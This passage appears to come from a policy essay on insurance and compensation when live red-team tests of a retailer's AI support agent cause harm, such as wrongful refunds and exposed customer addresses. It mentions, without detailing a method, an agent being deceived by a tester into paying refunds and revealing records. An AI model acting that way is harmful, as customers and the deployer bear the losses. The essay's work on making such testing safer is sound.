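Testing can also complicate insurance claims, whether or not AI is involved. Cyber policies often cover "unauthorized access", but the retailer authorized its tester. An insurer could argue that the addresses were exposed by a planned business activity rather than a breach. The retailer could reply that it never authorized access to those records. The outcome would depend on the policy's wording and on how clearly the test's scope excluded real customers.

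| Loss on the bad night | Policy that might pay | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | The tester's professional policy | Does it exclude AI, or work outside the agreed rules? |
| Investigation and notices | The retailer's cyber policy | Was the access unauthorized? |
| The customer's move | Either policy, once the customer claims | Who was at fault, and does the policy cover privacy claims? |

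Some cyber policies also cap coverage at a lower amount when a company pays out money because someone deceived it. An insurer might apply that cap to an agent's refunds, although it isn't clear that an agent can be deceived in the policy's sense of the word.

The retailer can prevent most of these disputes by describing the test to its insurer beforehand and asking for written confirmation of cover. It should also ask to see the tester's policy itself, because a certificate of insurance may not show what the policy excludes.

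### Ways to share the loss

The tester's insurance, a fund paid for by the deployer, or compulsory insurance could cover the loss. These arrangements can be combined.

| | Tester's insurance | Deployer-funded compensation | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the customer | The tester's insurer | The retailer | The insurer of whoever the law names |
| What the customer has to show | Usually that the tester was at fault | That the test caused the loss | Depends on the liability rule |
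| Main weakness | Too expensive for many independent testers | The retailer judges claims against itself | Insurers have little accident data |

**Tester's insurance** works best for professional firms. Suppose a test has a 0.5% chance of causing a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000, and an insurer might charge $1,500 to cover that and its own costs. That premium would add 10% to a firm's $15,000 fee, but it is three times an independent researcher's $500 bounty. A company that wants help from independent researchers should either insure them itself or give them a test copy of the system to attack.

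With **deployer-funded compensation**, the retailer promises before the test to pay anyone the test harms, without requiring them to prove fault. It might offer $100 to each person whose address the test exposed, plus any proven losses. On the bad night, this would cost $4,000 for the 40 addresses and $8,000 for the move. The retailer can use its logs to find the affected customers.

The problem is that the retailer would decide who qualifies. An independent person should settle disputes, and the retailer should place the money with a third party before the test so that customers still get paid if the retailer goes bankrupt. Public law can help in some of the remaining cases. The EU's directive lets member states use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people injured by defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

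**Compulsory insurance** for testers would work like car insurance, which many countries require because any driver might injure a stranger and be unable to pay. The EU already requires the outside testers of its largest banks to be insured. Insurers could also make tests safer by charging less when a tester has first run the test on a copy of the system or has a tested way to shut the agent down.

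It would be better to require insurance only for live tests that could seriously harm people outside the test. A requirement for all tests would go too far, because it would cover even a tester who emails a nonsense word about a $12 mug. Insurers also have few past accidents to base a price on, so they might charge far too much or refuse cover altogether. That would in effect let them decide which tests can happen.

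For the support agent, the retailer, as deployer, seems best placed to fund compensation, because it can prevent most accidents cheaply and identify the people they affect. If the tester was careless, the tester's insurance can then repay the retailer. The case for compulsory insurance is stronger for the cold-store agent, because a single outbreak of food poisoning could cost more than the retailer and the tester could pay together.
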